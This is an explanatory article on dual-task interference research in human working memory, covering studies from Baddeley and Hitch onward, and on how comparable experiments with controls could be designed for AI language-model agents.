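# Dual-Task Interference in AI Agents: Does a Second Duty Degrade Both Tasks, as It Does in Humans?

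## What is a dual-task experiment, and what would one look like for a language model?

Dual-task interference is the loss of performance when someone does two tasks at once instead of one alone. A person who does mental arithmetic while walking may slow down, get the sums wrong, or both. Psychologists have long used this effect to study how the mind divides its work. Much of that research concerns working memory, the limited system that holds information in mind while a person uses it. Since Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's experiments in the 1970s, many researchers have held that two tasks interfere with each other more when they use the same kind of material, such as when both are verbal.

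The same issue now arises for AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a software tool, reads the result and acts again. People often give an agent more than one task. A programmer who asks for a repair may also want the agent to watch for security warnings or post a progress note every few minutes. Adding the second task might make the agent worse at the repair, the second task, both or neither. Whether the similarity of the two tasks matters is a separate question, because both can suffer for unrelated reasons.

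### Measuring the cost

In a dual-task experiment a person does task A alone, task B alone, and then A and B together, and the experimenter scores each task every time. Write S for the score on a task done alone and D for the score on that same task when the person does it alongside the other. Then:

absolute dual-task cost = S − D

relative dual-task cost = 100 × (S − D) / S

An experiment gives two dual-task costs, one for each task. The relative form expresses the loss as a percentage of the person's single-task score. *The performance of stroke survivors in turning-while-walking*, in which people turned around mid-walk while taking a listening test, used the relative form because people's single-task scores might differ to begin with. The sign of the cost depends on the order of subtraction and on the measure. *Dual-Task Performance as a Potential Digital Biomarker of Aging* subtracts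 in the opposite order, D − S. For measures where a higher number is worse, such as reaction time or number of errors, S − D is negative when performance drops.

The two forms can also rank tasks differently. If one task's score falls from 90 points to 75 and another's falls from 30 to 20, the first loses more points (15 against 10), but the second loses a larger share of its score (33 percent against 17).

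To test whether similarity matters, an experimenter compares a same-domain pair, in which both tasks use one kind of material, with a cross-domain pair, in which one task is verbal, say, and the other spatial:

domain effect = cost in the same-domain pair − cost in the cross-domain pair

A positive number means that similar tasks interfere with each other more than dissimilar ones do, while a number near zero means that the second task interferes about equally regardless of its material.

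Gunduz Can, Schack and Koester (2017), in *Movement Interferes with Visuospatial Working Memory during the Encoding*, ran an experiment that shows the arithmetic well. A screen flashed either eight consonants or eight shapes scattered over a four-by-four grid, for half a second. People then wrote down as many letters as they could remember, or as many shapes as they could put in the right cells. In the dual condition they held a ball above the middle of a board while the items appeared, and fitted it onto a stick to the left or right before they wrote anything. The averages for 29 people were these:

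| Memory task | Items recalled, alone | Items recalled, with grasping | Absolute cost | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters (verbal) | 4.08 | 3.98 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| Shapes (visuospatial) | 3.73 | 3.07 | 0.66 | 17.7% |

Placing a ball on a stick is a spatial task, so the shapes form the same-domain pair and the letters form the cross-domain pair. The loss was 0.66 items for shapes and 0.10 for letters, so the domain effect is 0.56 items, or about 15 percentage points in relative terms. Chance could explain the loss on letters (p = 0.089), but the loss on shapes (p < 0.001) and the difference between the two losses were statistically significant.

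The experiment has two gaps that recur in tests of machines. First, nobody placed the ball without also memorising something, so grasping has no S, and nobody can calculate how much memorising impaired it. Placing the ball took 2.18 seconds with letters and 2.15 with shapes, so the shapes did not slow the hand more than the letters did, but either may have slowed it. Second, in the single condition people wrote their answers as soon as the items vanished, while in the dual condition they placed the ball first, which delayed recall by about two seconds. Some of the loss may therefore be ordinary forgetting. The delay was about the same for letters and shapes, so it could produce the domain effect only if people forget shapes faster than letters, which the design cannot rule out.

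### Why both tasks need a score

People can protect one task by neglecting the other. *Task Prioritization in Dual-Tasking* (Jansen, van Egmond and de Ridder, 2016) was motivated by the work of police officers, who drive to emergencies while radio messages come in. One officer admitted to not always hearing everything because of the driving. In the experiment, 21 students steered a car through a driving game with a paper map while they listened to news items and answered a question about each. Correct answers fell from 63.1 percent to 49.6 percent. The students had not been told which task to prioritize, and when asked afterwards, they differed in which one they had favoured. If only the answers were scored, a student who favoured listening could be mistaken for one who was good at multitasking.

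Scoring both tasks shows whether both get worse or only one does. In *Quantifying resource sharing in working memory* (Pougeon, Camos and colleagues, 2024), students memorised a series of letters and, after each letter, judged whether digits were odd or even, with both tasks set to each student's own limit. Memory accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.66 and accuracy on the digits from 0.83 to 0.58, relative drops of 25 and 30 percent. *Resource-sharing in multiple-component working memory* (Doherty and Logie, 2016) found interference in only one direction. When people had to remember more digits than they could normally hold, they became less accurate at a spatial judgement made at the same time, but making the spatial judgement harder did not affect their memory.

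A one-sided result is ambiguous, though, because it may reflect a choice to favor one task. Researchers can address this with a trade-off curve, which plots the score on one task against the score on the other and shows the best combinations a person can reach at full effort. *On the Economy of the Human Processing System* (Navon and Gopher, 1977) calls this curve the performance operating characteristic, a name taken from Norman and Bobrow (1975).

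Sperling and Dosher (1986), in *Strategy and Optimization in Human Information Processing*, explain the idea with a hypothetical student who wants to attend two classes in adjacent rooms. Class A runs from noon to three and class B from two to four. The student may change rooms once. Each exam covers its lectures evenly, so the student loses a fixed share of the exam's marks for each hour of that class missed. A student who attended only one of the classes, in full, would score 100 percent on its exam.

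| Student leaves A at | Exam A | Exam B | Cost on A | Cost on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:00 | 67% | 100% | 33 | 0 |
| 2:24 | 80% | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| 3:00 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 50 |

The student's ability and the timetable are the same in every row. Only the time of leaving differs, and it determines whether the student loses points in A, in both classes, or in B. If the classes did not overlap, the student could score 100 percent in both, which Sperling and Dosher call the independence point. The distance between the curve and that point measures how badly two tasks conflict.

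To trace a real curve, an experimenter has to change how much people care about each task without changing the tasks themselves. Navon and Gopher consider this the only legitimate method, and they would do it through instructions or pay-offs. *Dividing Attention Between Tasks* used pay-offs. People earned points for each task separately, so the researchers could make either one worth more. Sperling and Melchner used instructions. People watched arrays of characters flash by at four per second and looked for one target in the outer ring and another in the centre. They were told to give 90 percent of their attention to one, or to the other, or to split it evenly. When the targets were a large digit outside and a small one inside, each gain on one came with an almost equal loss on the other. People did worst when they had to find a digit among letters and a letter among digits. They reached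 about 54 percent of their solo performance, compared with the 50 percent they would have reached by doing one task and skipping the other.

This matters for the domain effect, which compares two pairs of tasks. If an experimenter measures only one point for each pair, people may have divided their effort differently in the two pairs, and what looks like an effect of similarity may be an effect of priorities. Sperling and Dosher conclude that the comparison requires whole curves. An experimenter without whole curves can at least report how much performance drops on each task in both pairs. If both drops are larger in the same-domain pair, a shift of effort from one task to the other is a poor explanation.

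### From people to language models

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is everything it can use at a given moment, including the instructions, any documents or images, and whatever it has written so far. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. A part of the computation called attention controls how information moves between tokens. At each position, the model gives numerical weights to the tokens before it, and tokens with higher weights contribute more. Each set of weights adds up to one, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the rest.

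Before they answer, many current models work the problem out in text called a reasoning trace. The trace becomes part of the context, and later tokens can build on it. An agent's context also includes the results of each tool call, and it may grow very long during a job.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it cannot write two answers simultaneously. It can do two tasks together only in the sense that one context holds both and one output interleaves the work on them. Some human experiments have the same structure. In *Strategic Adaptation to Task Characteristics, Incentives, and Individual Differences in Dual-Tasking*, people typed a string of twenty digits and also kept a wandering cursor inside a circle, but they could see and control only one task at a time and had to decide when to switch. Sperling and Dosher's definition of concurrent tasks also allows this, because it requires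 a person to perform every task on each trial, but not necessarily at the same moment. In one of their examples, a school pupil must pass every course to graduate, so a single trial lasts years.

The comparison with switching is imperfect. A student who switches between two classes hears only one at a time, but a model can draw on its whole context when it computes each token, so the text of one task may influence its output on the other.

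A model's second task can be one of three kinds, each scored differently. The simplest is a second question, such as a geography question in the same prompt as an algebra problem. This kind is most like the laboratory experiments on people, because the model must answer both questions and each answer is either right or wrong.

Another kind is watching for an event. For example, an agent tidying a database might be told to stop if a certain account name appears in the logs. At most steps there is nothing to do, and the hard part is still acting on the instruction when the name finally appears. Psychologists call the human version prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intention at the right cue while busy with something else. If only caught events counted, an agent that raised the alarm at every step would score well. The scoring rule in *Transfer Effects to a Multimodal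 Dual-Task after Working Memory Training*, where people pressed a button whenever a memorised item appeared, avoids this by subtracting false alarms from hits.

The last kind is a report. It may be a standing duty, meaning an instruction that applies throughout a task, such as "end every message with a status tag", or a summary due at certain points. An experimenter can score whether the report arrives, whether it is on time, and whether it is true. Reporting could also help the agent with its other task. Navon and Gopher point out that two tasks can help each other when the output of one makes the other easier, and a progress note stays in the context, where the agent can use it later.

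### Controls

A test needs four precautions to distinguish dual-task interference from other causes of poor performance. The most basic is to run each task alone, including the second task, which the grasping study did not include as a separate condition. For an agent that monitors logs during another task, this means a run in which it sees the same logs and only has to monitor them. Without that run, a missed warning could mean that the model is bad at spotting such warnings even when it has nothing else to do.

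Length needs a control because a second task adds text, and a longer context could lower the score by itself. A matched-length control adds as much text as the second task would but asks for nothing extra. If L is the score in that condition, the total cost splits in two:

S − D = (S − L) + (L − D)

If a model scored 90 on a task alone, 84 with idle text added and 78 with a real second task, the total drop would be 12 points, 6 from the added length and 6 from the second task. In human experiments, the equivalent control is for time. When Pougeon and colleagues tested memory alone, they kept the six-second gaps between letters and filled them with a flickering circle instead of digits, so that the effect of delay would not be mistaken for interference. Palmer, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided*, showed people the same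 two stimuli in both conditions and varied only whether they had to judge one or both. The choice of filler matters because, as Navon and Gopher note, a stimulus that people try to ignore may still take up some of their processing. For a model, a question it is told to skip is a different control from neutral prose, and a careful experimenter would run both.

Each task must also be hard enough that interference would lower the score, but not so hard that the score is already near its minimum. Sperling and Dosher criticise a well-known 1972 experiment by Allport, Antonis and Reynolds on the first ground. People repeated a spoken message aloud almost without error, whether or not they were also trying to memorise words or pictures. This doesn't show whether their repetition of a harder message would have suffered. Pougeon and colleagues and Doherty and Logie dealt with the problem of difficulty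 by measuring each person's limit first and setting the difficulty around it. An experimenter can do much the same with a model by choosing problems that it solves some of the time.

Finally, the prompts should have the same format in every condition. If the single-task prompt asks for a bare answer and the dual-task prompt asks for a numbered list with headings, the format could account for a difference in performance. The order of the instructions and any limit on output length should also stay the same.

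Average scores can hide interference even in a well-controlled experiment. Palmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Bonnel and others in which people watched two lights for a brief brightening. Overall, people were about as accurate when judging both lights as when judging one. But when they judged both, they were right 82 percent of the time if the two lights called for the same answer and only 67 percent if the answers differed. When they judged only one, the figures were 77 and 78 percent. One light influenced the judgement of the other, which helped about as often as it hurt. To detect this in a model, an experimenter has to break the scores down by whether the two tasks call for the same answer.

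## Where does the claim that similar tasks interfere more come from?

The claim grew out of research on what short-term memory is for. Around 1970, many psychologists thought of short-term memory as a single store that held a few items for a few seconds. Atkinson and Shiffrin, among others, held that people also used this store to reason, understand language and learn. In *Working Memory* (1974), Baddeley and Hitch objected that there was very little evidence for this. Shallice and Warrington had even found evidence against it in a patient who could repeat back only two digits but had no general trouble with learning or comprehension.

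Baddeley and Hitch tried to put healthy students in the patient's position by filling their short-term memory with irrelevant digits or letters. If thinking depends on short-term memory, filling it should impair thinking. All ten of their experiments used verbal tasks, so they could show that a second task impairs performance, but not that it does so more when the tasks are similar.

### Remembering digits while reasoning

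In the reasoning task, a student read a sentence about the order of two letters, such as "A is not preceded by B", followed by a pair such as AB. The student then pressed a key to mark the sentence true or false (here it is true). The 32 sentences included active, passive, positive and negative forms.

A small memory load did no measurable harm. Twenty-four students took 3.20 seconds per sentence with nothing to remember and 3.31 seconds while remembering either one or two letters, a difference that chance could explain. They almost always recalled the letters.

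The next experiment raised the load to six letters, which is close to the limit for many people. Students heard the letters, judged a sentence and then tried to repeat the letters in order. In the control condition they judged the sentence before hearing the letters, so they memorised just as many but never had to remember them while reasoning. Baddeley and Hitch told 12 students that both tasks mattered, and another 12 that a reasoning time would count only if the letters were all correct.

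| Instruction | Reasoning time, control | Reasoning time, six letters held | Letters recalled, control | Letters recalled after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both tasks matter | 3.27 s | 3.46 s | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Letters must be correct | 2.73 s | 4.73 s | 5.8 | 5.0 |

The first group reasoned at almost its normal speed but lost 1.8 letters. The second lost only 0.8 letters but took two seconds longer per sentence. As in the grasping experiment, some of the loss on the memory task may be ordinary forgetting, because students in the control condition recalled the letters immediately.

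There was also a problem with the second group's extra two seconds. The delay was about the same for easy and hard sentences, which suggested that the students had first rehearsed the letters and only then started to reason. They may have been taking turns between the tasks. To prevent this, Baddeley and Hitch had 12 students speak aloud the whole time they were reasoning, at four to five words per second:

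| What the student said | Reasoning time | Reasoning errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.79 s | 8.1% |
| "The", over and over | 3.13 s | 10.6% |
| "One" to "six", over and over | 3.22 s | 5.6% |
| Six random digits, new each time | 4.27 s | 10.3% |

The random digits made reasoning 53 percent slower, but errors rose by only about two percentage points. Speaking by itself explains little of this, since saying "the" or counting slowed reasoning by an amount small enough to be chance. This time the load slowed passive and negative sentences more than simple ones, as expected if the digits took up something reasoning needs. Baddeley and Hitch give no score for the digits in this experiment, so it shows worse performance on only one of the two tasks.

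### Why a single store did not fit

Results were similar for prose and word lists. In one experiment, 15 students listened to short passages while digits appeared on a screen. They either copied the digits as they appeared, or memorised them three or six at a time and wrote them down after they vanished. The amount of writing was the same in every condition. Students scored 5.9 out of 8 for comprehension when copying, 5.6 when remembering three digits and 4.8 when remembering six. Only the drop at six digits was statistically reliable.

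In another experiment, students had to recall lists of 16 unrelated words. Those who held six digits in mind recalled 35.2 percent of the words, compared with 43.9 percent for those with no digits. After a 30-second delay, the figures were 24.5 and 35.5 percent. Holding three digits lowered recall by only two or three percentage points.

People usually recall the last few words of a list especially well, and the standard explanation was that those words are still in the short-term store. Baddeley and Hitch had students memorise and write down digits throughout a list. With six digits at a time, overall recall fell from 31.8 to 24.8 percent, but the advantage of the last words remained. This result was the hardest to explain with a single store, because if the digits had filled it, there should have been little room left for those words.

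The reasoning results support the same conclusion. If one small store both held the digits and supported the reasoning, six digits should have left almost no room to reason, and performance should have collapsed. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, instead describe the interference as "moderate but far from catastrophic". A single store could be larger than the digit limit suggests, but then the limit must come from something narrower than the whole store, which is close to what Baddeley and Hitch concluded.

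They also had evidence that the narrower part works with speech sounds. In three minutes, students solved about 43 reasoning problems when the names of the two letters sounded different (M and C) and about 40 when they sounded alike (B and P). Whether the letters looked alike made no difference. Students also took 0.2 seconds longer to judge whether a sentence made sense when it was full of similar sounds ("Red headed Ned said Ted fed in bed"), although they could read such sentences aloud as fast as others.

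### The model and its predictions

Baddeley and Hitch proposed that working memory has several parts. The *central executive* is a limited supply of attention that controls what a person does with information. The *phonological loop* holds a small amount of speech-like material, which fades quickly unless the person silently repeats it. A third part, later named the *visuospatial sketchpad*, holds images and locations. In their 1974 chapter, they wrote only that a comparable system for visual memory probably exists. In 2000 Baddeley added the *episodic buffer*, which combines material from the other parts and long-term memory into a whole, such as a scene with its dialogue. He and his colleagues renamed it the awareness buffer in 2026.

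On the 1974 account, the loop can hold two or three digits with almost no support from the executive. Six digits are more than it can easily hold, so storing them also uses some of the executive's capacity and leaves less for reasoning. That is why small loads barely impaired reasoning and large ones impaired it moderately.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loop and the sketchpad can each hold five items and the executive has six units of attention. Each item that does not fit in its own store takes up one of those units. The primary task requires holding four verbal items and uses three units of attention, and the second requires holding four items and uses two units.

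If the second task is also verbal, the pair needs eight places in a loop that has five. Three items spill over, so the executive needs 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 units and is two short. If the second task is spatial, its items go to the sketchpad and nothing spills over. The executive needs five units and has six. Changing the demands gives other results:

| Demands of the two tasks | Shortage, same-domain pair | Shortage, cross-domain pair | Difference |
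| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each task needs two more units of attention | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Each task has only two items to hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both tasks in a cross-domain pair still share the executive, so a cost in such a pair does not refute the model. Baddeley and Hitch cite an unpublished experiment by R. Lee that seems to show such a cost. People had to recognise pictures of local scenes while doing sums such as 27 times 42. They could still name each scene, but they made more mistakes about whether they had seen that exact view before. The lack of a domain effect does not refute the model either if the tasks are too light to overload a store.

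The model is less definite about which task suffers. A shortage must impair at least one task, but instructions can shift the impairment from one to the other, as the six-letter experiment showed. When a person tries to keep up both tasks, one would expect both to suffer. The trade-off inside the executive is also the weakest part of the 1974 account. Hitch and colleagues acknowledge that early dual-task studies gave it little support. The case for separate stores rests on different evidence.

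### Crossing verbal and spatial tasks

That evidence comes from experiments that use both kinds of material. The best known is by Lee Brooks, published in 1968. Byrne describes it in *Item Concreteness and Spatial Location as Sources of Conflict* (1972), a thesis that Brooks supervised. People memorised a drawing of a block capital F. With the drawing out of sight, they went round its corners in their heads, answering yes for each corner at the very top or bottom of the letter and no for the rest. They answered either by speaking or by pointing to a Y or an N on a sheet of paper. The Ys and Ns were staggered, so people had to watch where they pointed.

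Pointing was much slower than speaking, but this could simply be because pointing to staggered letters is slow. However, speaking was slower than pointing when Brooks had people memorise a sentence and classify its words. In the version that Pelz describes in *Visual Representations*, they answered yes for each noun and no for anything else.

The experiment is persuasive because pointing was slower than speaking for the letter F but faster for the sentence. A conflict between similar activities can explain this reversal, because picturing a letter competes with guiding the hand by eye, and going through a sentence silently competes with speech. If the time depended only on how hard the material was plus how slow the response was, pointing would be slower than speaking by the same amount in both cases.

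Even so, Brooks's study is not a full dual-task experiment in the sense used here, because it measured a single time for remembering and responding together. That time cannot show how much performance declined on each.

Byrne tested whether the effect extended to things with names. Students learned ten words in order, including *sun*, *bird*, *tractor* and *windmill*. Twelve students saw a drawing of a farm that contained all ten things, while the other 12 only heard the words. Everyone then classified each word from memory as an animal or not, or as man-made or not, and answered by speaking or pointing.

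The students who had seen the farm took 3.2 seconds longer to go through the list when they pointed than when they spoke, and all 12 were slower that way. Those who had only heard the words were 0.15 seconds faster when they pointed. The words and the responses were the same in both groups, so the conflict must have come from how people had learned the list. Students who had seen the farm spoke their answers faster than the others but pointed about as fast, so the picture gave them an advantage that they lost when they pointed.

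Two of Byrne's other findings complicate the idea that similar tasks interfere more. First, layout mattered more than how easy each word was to picture, since a list of concrete words caused a visual conflict only when something arranged them in space. This may explain why several researchers failed to replicate a 1971 result by Atwood, who had reported visual interference with memory for phrases such as "nudist devouring a bird". Second, the conflict disappeared when Byrne arranged the answer sheet to match the remembered picture, so people can apparently do two spatial tasks together without conflict if the layouts match.

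Baddeley, Grant, Wight and Thomson (1975) came closer to testing two separate tasks. They adapted Brooks's material into two memory tests, one encouraging people to use a mental image and the other to use words. During the tests, people also had to keep a stylus on a rotating spot of light. Tracking the light severely disrupted memory that relied on imagery but did not affect memory that relied on words, so the effect on the memory task depended on domain. Hitch and colleagues describe only the loss on memory, so we can't tell from their account whether holding an image also made people worse at tracking the light.

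Researchers later tested whether the light interfered because it was visual or because it was spatial. Baddeley and Lieberman (1980) had blindfolded people follow a moving sound, which is spatial but not visual, and had others judge the brightness of a light, which is visual but not spatial. The results suggested that the imagery in these tests was spatial. Logie (1986) found a visual kind as well. People learned spoken lists of nouns either by picturing them or by repeating them, and irrelevant drawings or patches of colour disrupted those who pictured the nouns more than those who repeated them. Hitch and colleagues cite Logie, Zucco and Baddeley (1990) among the studies that led them to divide the sketchpad into visual and spatial parts. "Same domain" can therefore be too coarse a label, since two tasks that both look visuospatial may use different parts.

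Other researchers paired a verbal memory task with a visual one, and some found that neither interfered much with the other. *Asymmetric cross-domain interference between two working memory tasks* reports that a verbal load impaired visual memory but a visual load hardly affected verbal memory. Researchers still dispute such findings.

### Occupying the inner voice

Some students repeated "the" while reasoning, a technique that is now standard and known as *articulatory suppression*. It keeps the speech system busy while giving people almost nothing extra to remember, so if it worsens memory for a list, people were probably repeating the list silently. In an experiment reported by Baddeley and Hitch, 16 students whispered "hiya" twice a second while they studied lists of ten words. They recalled fewer words, and the loss was clearest when they had read the words instead of hearing them.

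This difference fits the model, in which spoken words enter the phonological loop directly but written words must first be turned into silent speech, a step that suppression interferes with. Suppression also removed the usual advantage of words that are quick to say over words that take longer, which is consistent with the idea that people keep a list in memory by rehearsing it. Later researchers have questioned whether speaking time causes that advantage.

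The size of the effect depends on the task. Repeating "the" slowed reasoning by only 0.34 seconds, which may have been due to chance, although Hammerton (1969) found reliable interference on the same task when people recited "Mary had a little lamb". *Differences in Verbal and Visuospatial Forward and Backward Order Recall* (Donolato, Giofrè and Mammarella, 2017) summarises an analysis of 16 experiments that found very large effects on recalling verbal lists in order.

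Suppression is most useful for testing the domain claim when the experiment also includes a spatial equivalent, such as tapping out a pattern with the hand. Donolato and colleagues describe one such experiment by Vandierendonck and others, in which 25 students had to remember the order in which blocks on a screen lit up. Tapping impaired their memory whether they recalled the blocks forwards or backwards. Suppression had no effect on forward recall, but it did impair backward recall of longer sequences. This suggests that a task that looks purely spatial may also draw on speech when it is hard enough.

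### What a language model would have to show

To match the pattern that the multicomponent model predicts, a language model would need to lose performance on both tasks, and lose more when the tasks are alike. Write C(verbal, spatial) for the dual-task cost on a verbal task when the other task is spatial, and so on for the other pairs. The domain effect then has to appear for both kinds of material:

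C(verbal, verbal) > C(verbal, spatial)

C(spatial, spatial) > C(spatial, verbal)

Both inequalities must hold. If a verbal second task impaired every primary task more than a spatial one did, the first inequality would hold simply because the verbal task was harder. Brooks's reversal ruled out this kind of explanation in people, and a test of models needs the same crossed design. Same-domain pairs must also reduce performance on both the primary and the second task, under instructions to do both well. Cross-domain pairs may reduce performance less, or not at all.

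The hardest part may be deciding what counts as spatial for a language model. A maze described in words is a spatial problem, but the model receives it as text, just as it does a vocabulary question. Byrne's students treated the same ten words differently depending on whether they had seen a picture, so the subject of a task does not reliably predict how anyone stores the information. An experimenter could present the maze both as text and as an image. If the domain effect appeared only with the image, the input format would explain it better than the spatial nature of the problem.

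## How well does the claim hold up in people?

Researchers broadly agree that people do worse at two demanding tasks at the same time than at one alone, but disagree about why. The main theories' predictions differ most for unlike tasks, such as remembering letters while judging locations.

### What the rival theories predict

*Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) compares three of the theories, with predictions from each one's own supporters. Robert Logie's version of the multicomponent model emphasizes separate stores most. In his version, people can remember letters and judge locations together with little loss on either, as long as neither task overloads its part of the system. When a store is full, people turn to other resources, for example by picturing letters they can't keep repeating to themselves, and even dissimilar tasks may then conflict.

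Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos propose a single supply of attention that can serve only one task at a time. In their *time-based resource-sharing* model, memories fade while attention is busy elsewhere, and people restore them in the gaps. The important quantity is what they call cognitive load:

cognitive load = time the second task occupies attention / total time available

Suppose a judgement takes half a second. Four judgements in eight seconds give a load of 0.25, and eight give a load of 0.5. Memory should be worse at 0.5 whether the judgements concern words or shapes. Verbal memory is an exception in the model because people can also maintain it by silent repetition, so a second task that disrupts inner speech can impair it further.

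In Nelson Cowan's *embedded-processes* model, working memory is the currently active part of long-term memory, together with a focus of attention that holds about three to five items. Any two tasks must share this focus. Items with similar features can also interfere with each other, so performance may drop somewhat more when the tasks are similar. Klaus Oberauer gives this kind of interference a larger role. If overlapping features cause the interference, "verbal" and "spatial" are only rough labels, and two verbal tasks with very different contents might not interfere much.

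Two other theories come from research on multitasking in general. *Do Mental Processes Share a Domain-General Resource?* (Vergauwe, Barrouillet and Camos, 2010) describes Christopher Wickens's proposal that people have separate resources for different stages of processing, for verbal and spatial material, and for different senses. Harold Pashler argued instead that people have a central bottleneck. In his account, they can choose a response for only one task at a time, so the other task has to wait, whatever kind of material it involves.

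| Theory | Cost when the tasks are unlike | Extra cost when they are alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate stores (Logie) | Little or none, unless a store is overloaded | Yes |
| Attention shared over time (Barrouillet and Camos) | Yes, rising with cognitive load | Little, except through inner speech |
| Central focus (Cowan) | Yes | Some, from overlapping features |
| Interference between contents (Oberauer) | Some | Yes, as far as features overlap |
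| Multiple resources (Wickens) | Little or none, unless they share a stage or a sense | Yes |
| Central bottleneck (Pashler) | Yes, mainly as delay | None from the material itself |

A drop in performance when people combine two tasks from different domains therefore rules out only the strictest form of the separate-stores theory. To tell the other theories apart, researchers need to know how large the drop is and when it appears.

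### Unlike tasks interfere too

Vergauwe and colleagues tested all four pairings of verbal and visuospatial tasks. Ninety-six students remembered either letters or the positions of a red square in a series of grids. After each item, they made a run of quick judgements, either about whether words named animals or about whether a line would fit between two dots. At low load they made four judgements in eight seconds, and at high load they made eight. Their average memory spans, in items, were these:

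| Remembered | Judged | Low load | High load | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | Words | 5.36 | 4.72 | 0.64 |
| Letters | Lines | 5.56 | 5.17 | 0.39 |
| Locations | Words | 2.99 | 2.38 | 0.61 |
| Locations | Lines | 2.98 | 2.12 | 0.86 |

A heavier load lowered recall in every pairing, including the two cross-domain ones. The need to coordinate two tasks is a poor explanation for the drop on its own, because the students had to do that at both loads. This addresses Navon and Gopher's objection that coordination may impair performance even if the tasks share nothing else.

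Cross-domain costs can appear even when people have practised the second task thoroughly. Foerster, Carbone and Schneider (2014), in *Long-term memory-based control of attention in multi-step tasks requires working memory*, trained ten students to recite a poem at about seven syllables per second and to stack plastic cups in a fixed order at top speed. The students then kept four letters or three locations in mind for 20 seconds while they recited, stacked or did nothing. The table gives the percentage of sequences they recalled perfectly:

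| Remembered | Doing nothing | Stacking cups | Reciting the poem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | 88% | 90% | 18% |
| Locations | 83% | 45% | 50% |

Reciting aloud impaired memory for both letters and locations. Some of the loss on letters probably comes from speaking, which acts like articulatory suppression. Such suppression would explain the loss on locations only if the students had been putting the locations into words. Stacking, however, did not impair memory for letters, as we would expect if letters and locations were held in separate stores. The study is small, with six trials of each combination per person, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

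Doherty and Logie argue that experiments of this sort can make separate systems look like a shared one if everyone gets tasks of the same difficulty. Some people will be working beyond their limits and will draw on whatever other resources they have, so dissimilar tasks will interfere. This is another reason to set the difficulty around each person's limit.

### An experiment that the rivals designed together

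The theories' supporters tested this in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on an experiment and record their predictions before seeing the results. According to Logie's lecture *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, the organisers invited Cowan to join as a third party.

Doherty and colleagues ran four experiments with 192 people in Britain and Switzerland. They first found the longest list of letters and the fastest series of sums that each person could handle with at least 80 percent accuracy. In the dual task, people saw or heard their letters, spent ten seconds checking sums such as "3 + 5 = 8", and then recalled the letters in order. The instructions favoured neither task. When people did one task alone, flashing circles replaced the sums, or beeps replaced the letters, which kept the timing the same.

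People read the letters and typed their answers in Experiments 1 and 3, and heard the letters and spoke their answers in Experiments 2 and 4. Experiments 1 and 2 included conditions with and without articulatory suppression, in which people repeated "ba". In Experiments 3 and 4, people repeated "ba" throughout, including while the researchers measured their limits. Because they couldn't boost their scores by rehearsing silently, they were given shorter lists, which should have been closer to what a separate verbal store could hold unaided.

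Here is what each camp predicted about the drop in performance when people do two tasks at once, along with the results. The observed figures give each drop relative to the typical difference between people, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Experiment and task | Logie | Barrouillet and Camos | Cowan | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, letters | Small | Medium | Large | 0.73 |
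| 1, sums | None | Medium | Large | None |
| 2, letters | None | Medium | Medium | 1.21 |
| 2, sums | None | Small or medium | Medium | 0.43 |
| 3, letters | None or small | Medium | Larger than in 1 and 2 | 1.64 |
| 3, sums | None | Large | None | None |
| 4, letters | None or small | At least as large as in 3 | Larger than in 2 | 1.32 |
| 4, sums | None or small | Some | None | 0.42 |

Logie's camp was wrong about memory in all four experiments. The last two are the strongest evidence against it, because their conditions most favored a separate memory store, yet the memory losses were even larger. The other camps correctly expected memory to suffer but were sometimes wrong about the sums. Barrouillet and Camos's camp predicted that performance on the sums would get worse in every experiment, but it didn't in Experiments 1 and 3. Cowan's camp made the same mistake in Experiment 1. After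 the first two experiments it changed its prediction to no decline, which was wrong for Experiment 4.

Each camp offered an explanation afterwards, but the experiments did not test any of them. Barrouillet and Camos's side suggested that people put the sums first because each one demanded an immediate answer. Cowan's side suggested that recalling a familiar sum takes up attention in a way that people cannot interrupt. Logie's side suggested that even the shorter lists exceeded the true capacity of the verbal store.

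The camps also disagree about how much the losses matter. In the first two experiments, memory accuracy fell by only about 10 and 15 percentage points. Logie's side stresses how much people still remembered, while the others stress that performance dropped at all.

These experiments always paired letters with sums, so they cannot show whether similarity between the two tasks matters. It is also unclear whether letters and sums count as similar, because Doherty and colleagues describe the sums as processing "in a different domain" in one passage and as a verbal task in another.

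The earlier experiments by Doherty and Logie used a more clearly spatial task, in which students judged whether boxes appeared in the top or bottom half of a screen. The data favoured no effect of harder judgements on digit span by about seven to one, even though the boxes sometimes came faster than the student's own limit. Remembering a list one digit shorter than the student's limit did not seem to affect the judgements either. The contrast with the letters and sums fits the idea that unlike tasks interfere less, but the difference may instead arise because checking a sum takes more attention than locating a box.

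### Do both tasks get worse?

In people, performance usually declines on both tasks, although often unequally. In *What affects the magnitude of age-related dual-task costs in working memory?*, Jaroslawska, Rhodes and colleagues (2020) reported large declines in both. The 119 younger and older adults remembered letters while classifying words or pictures, with the difficulty of each task set to the person's own limit. On the scale used in the table above, the decline was 1.89 for memory and 1.78 for classification. Unlike in the earlier collaboration, participants saw a running score that weighted both tasks equally, which may have discouraged them from neglecting either one.

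Pougeon and colleagues, whose students lost accuracy on both letters and digits, measured how fully the tasks shared a resource. They expressed each dual-task score as a percentage of the person's limit on that task and added the two. A total near 200 would mean that the tasks were largely independent. If the tasks used one resource, and each score rose in proportion to its share, the total should be no more than 100. The students' total was 124. In a second group, who repeated "ba bi bou" to block silent rehearsal, it was 107. Verbal rehearsal therefore seems to provide some capacity that the digit task doesn't use, but without it, a gain on one task comes with a nearly equal percentage loss on the other.

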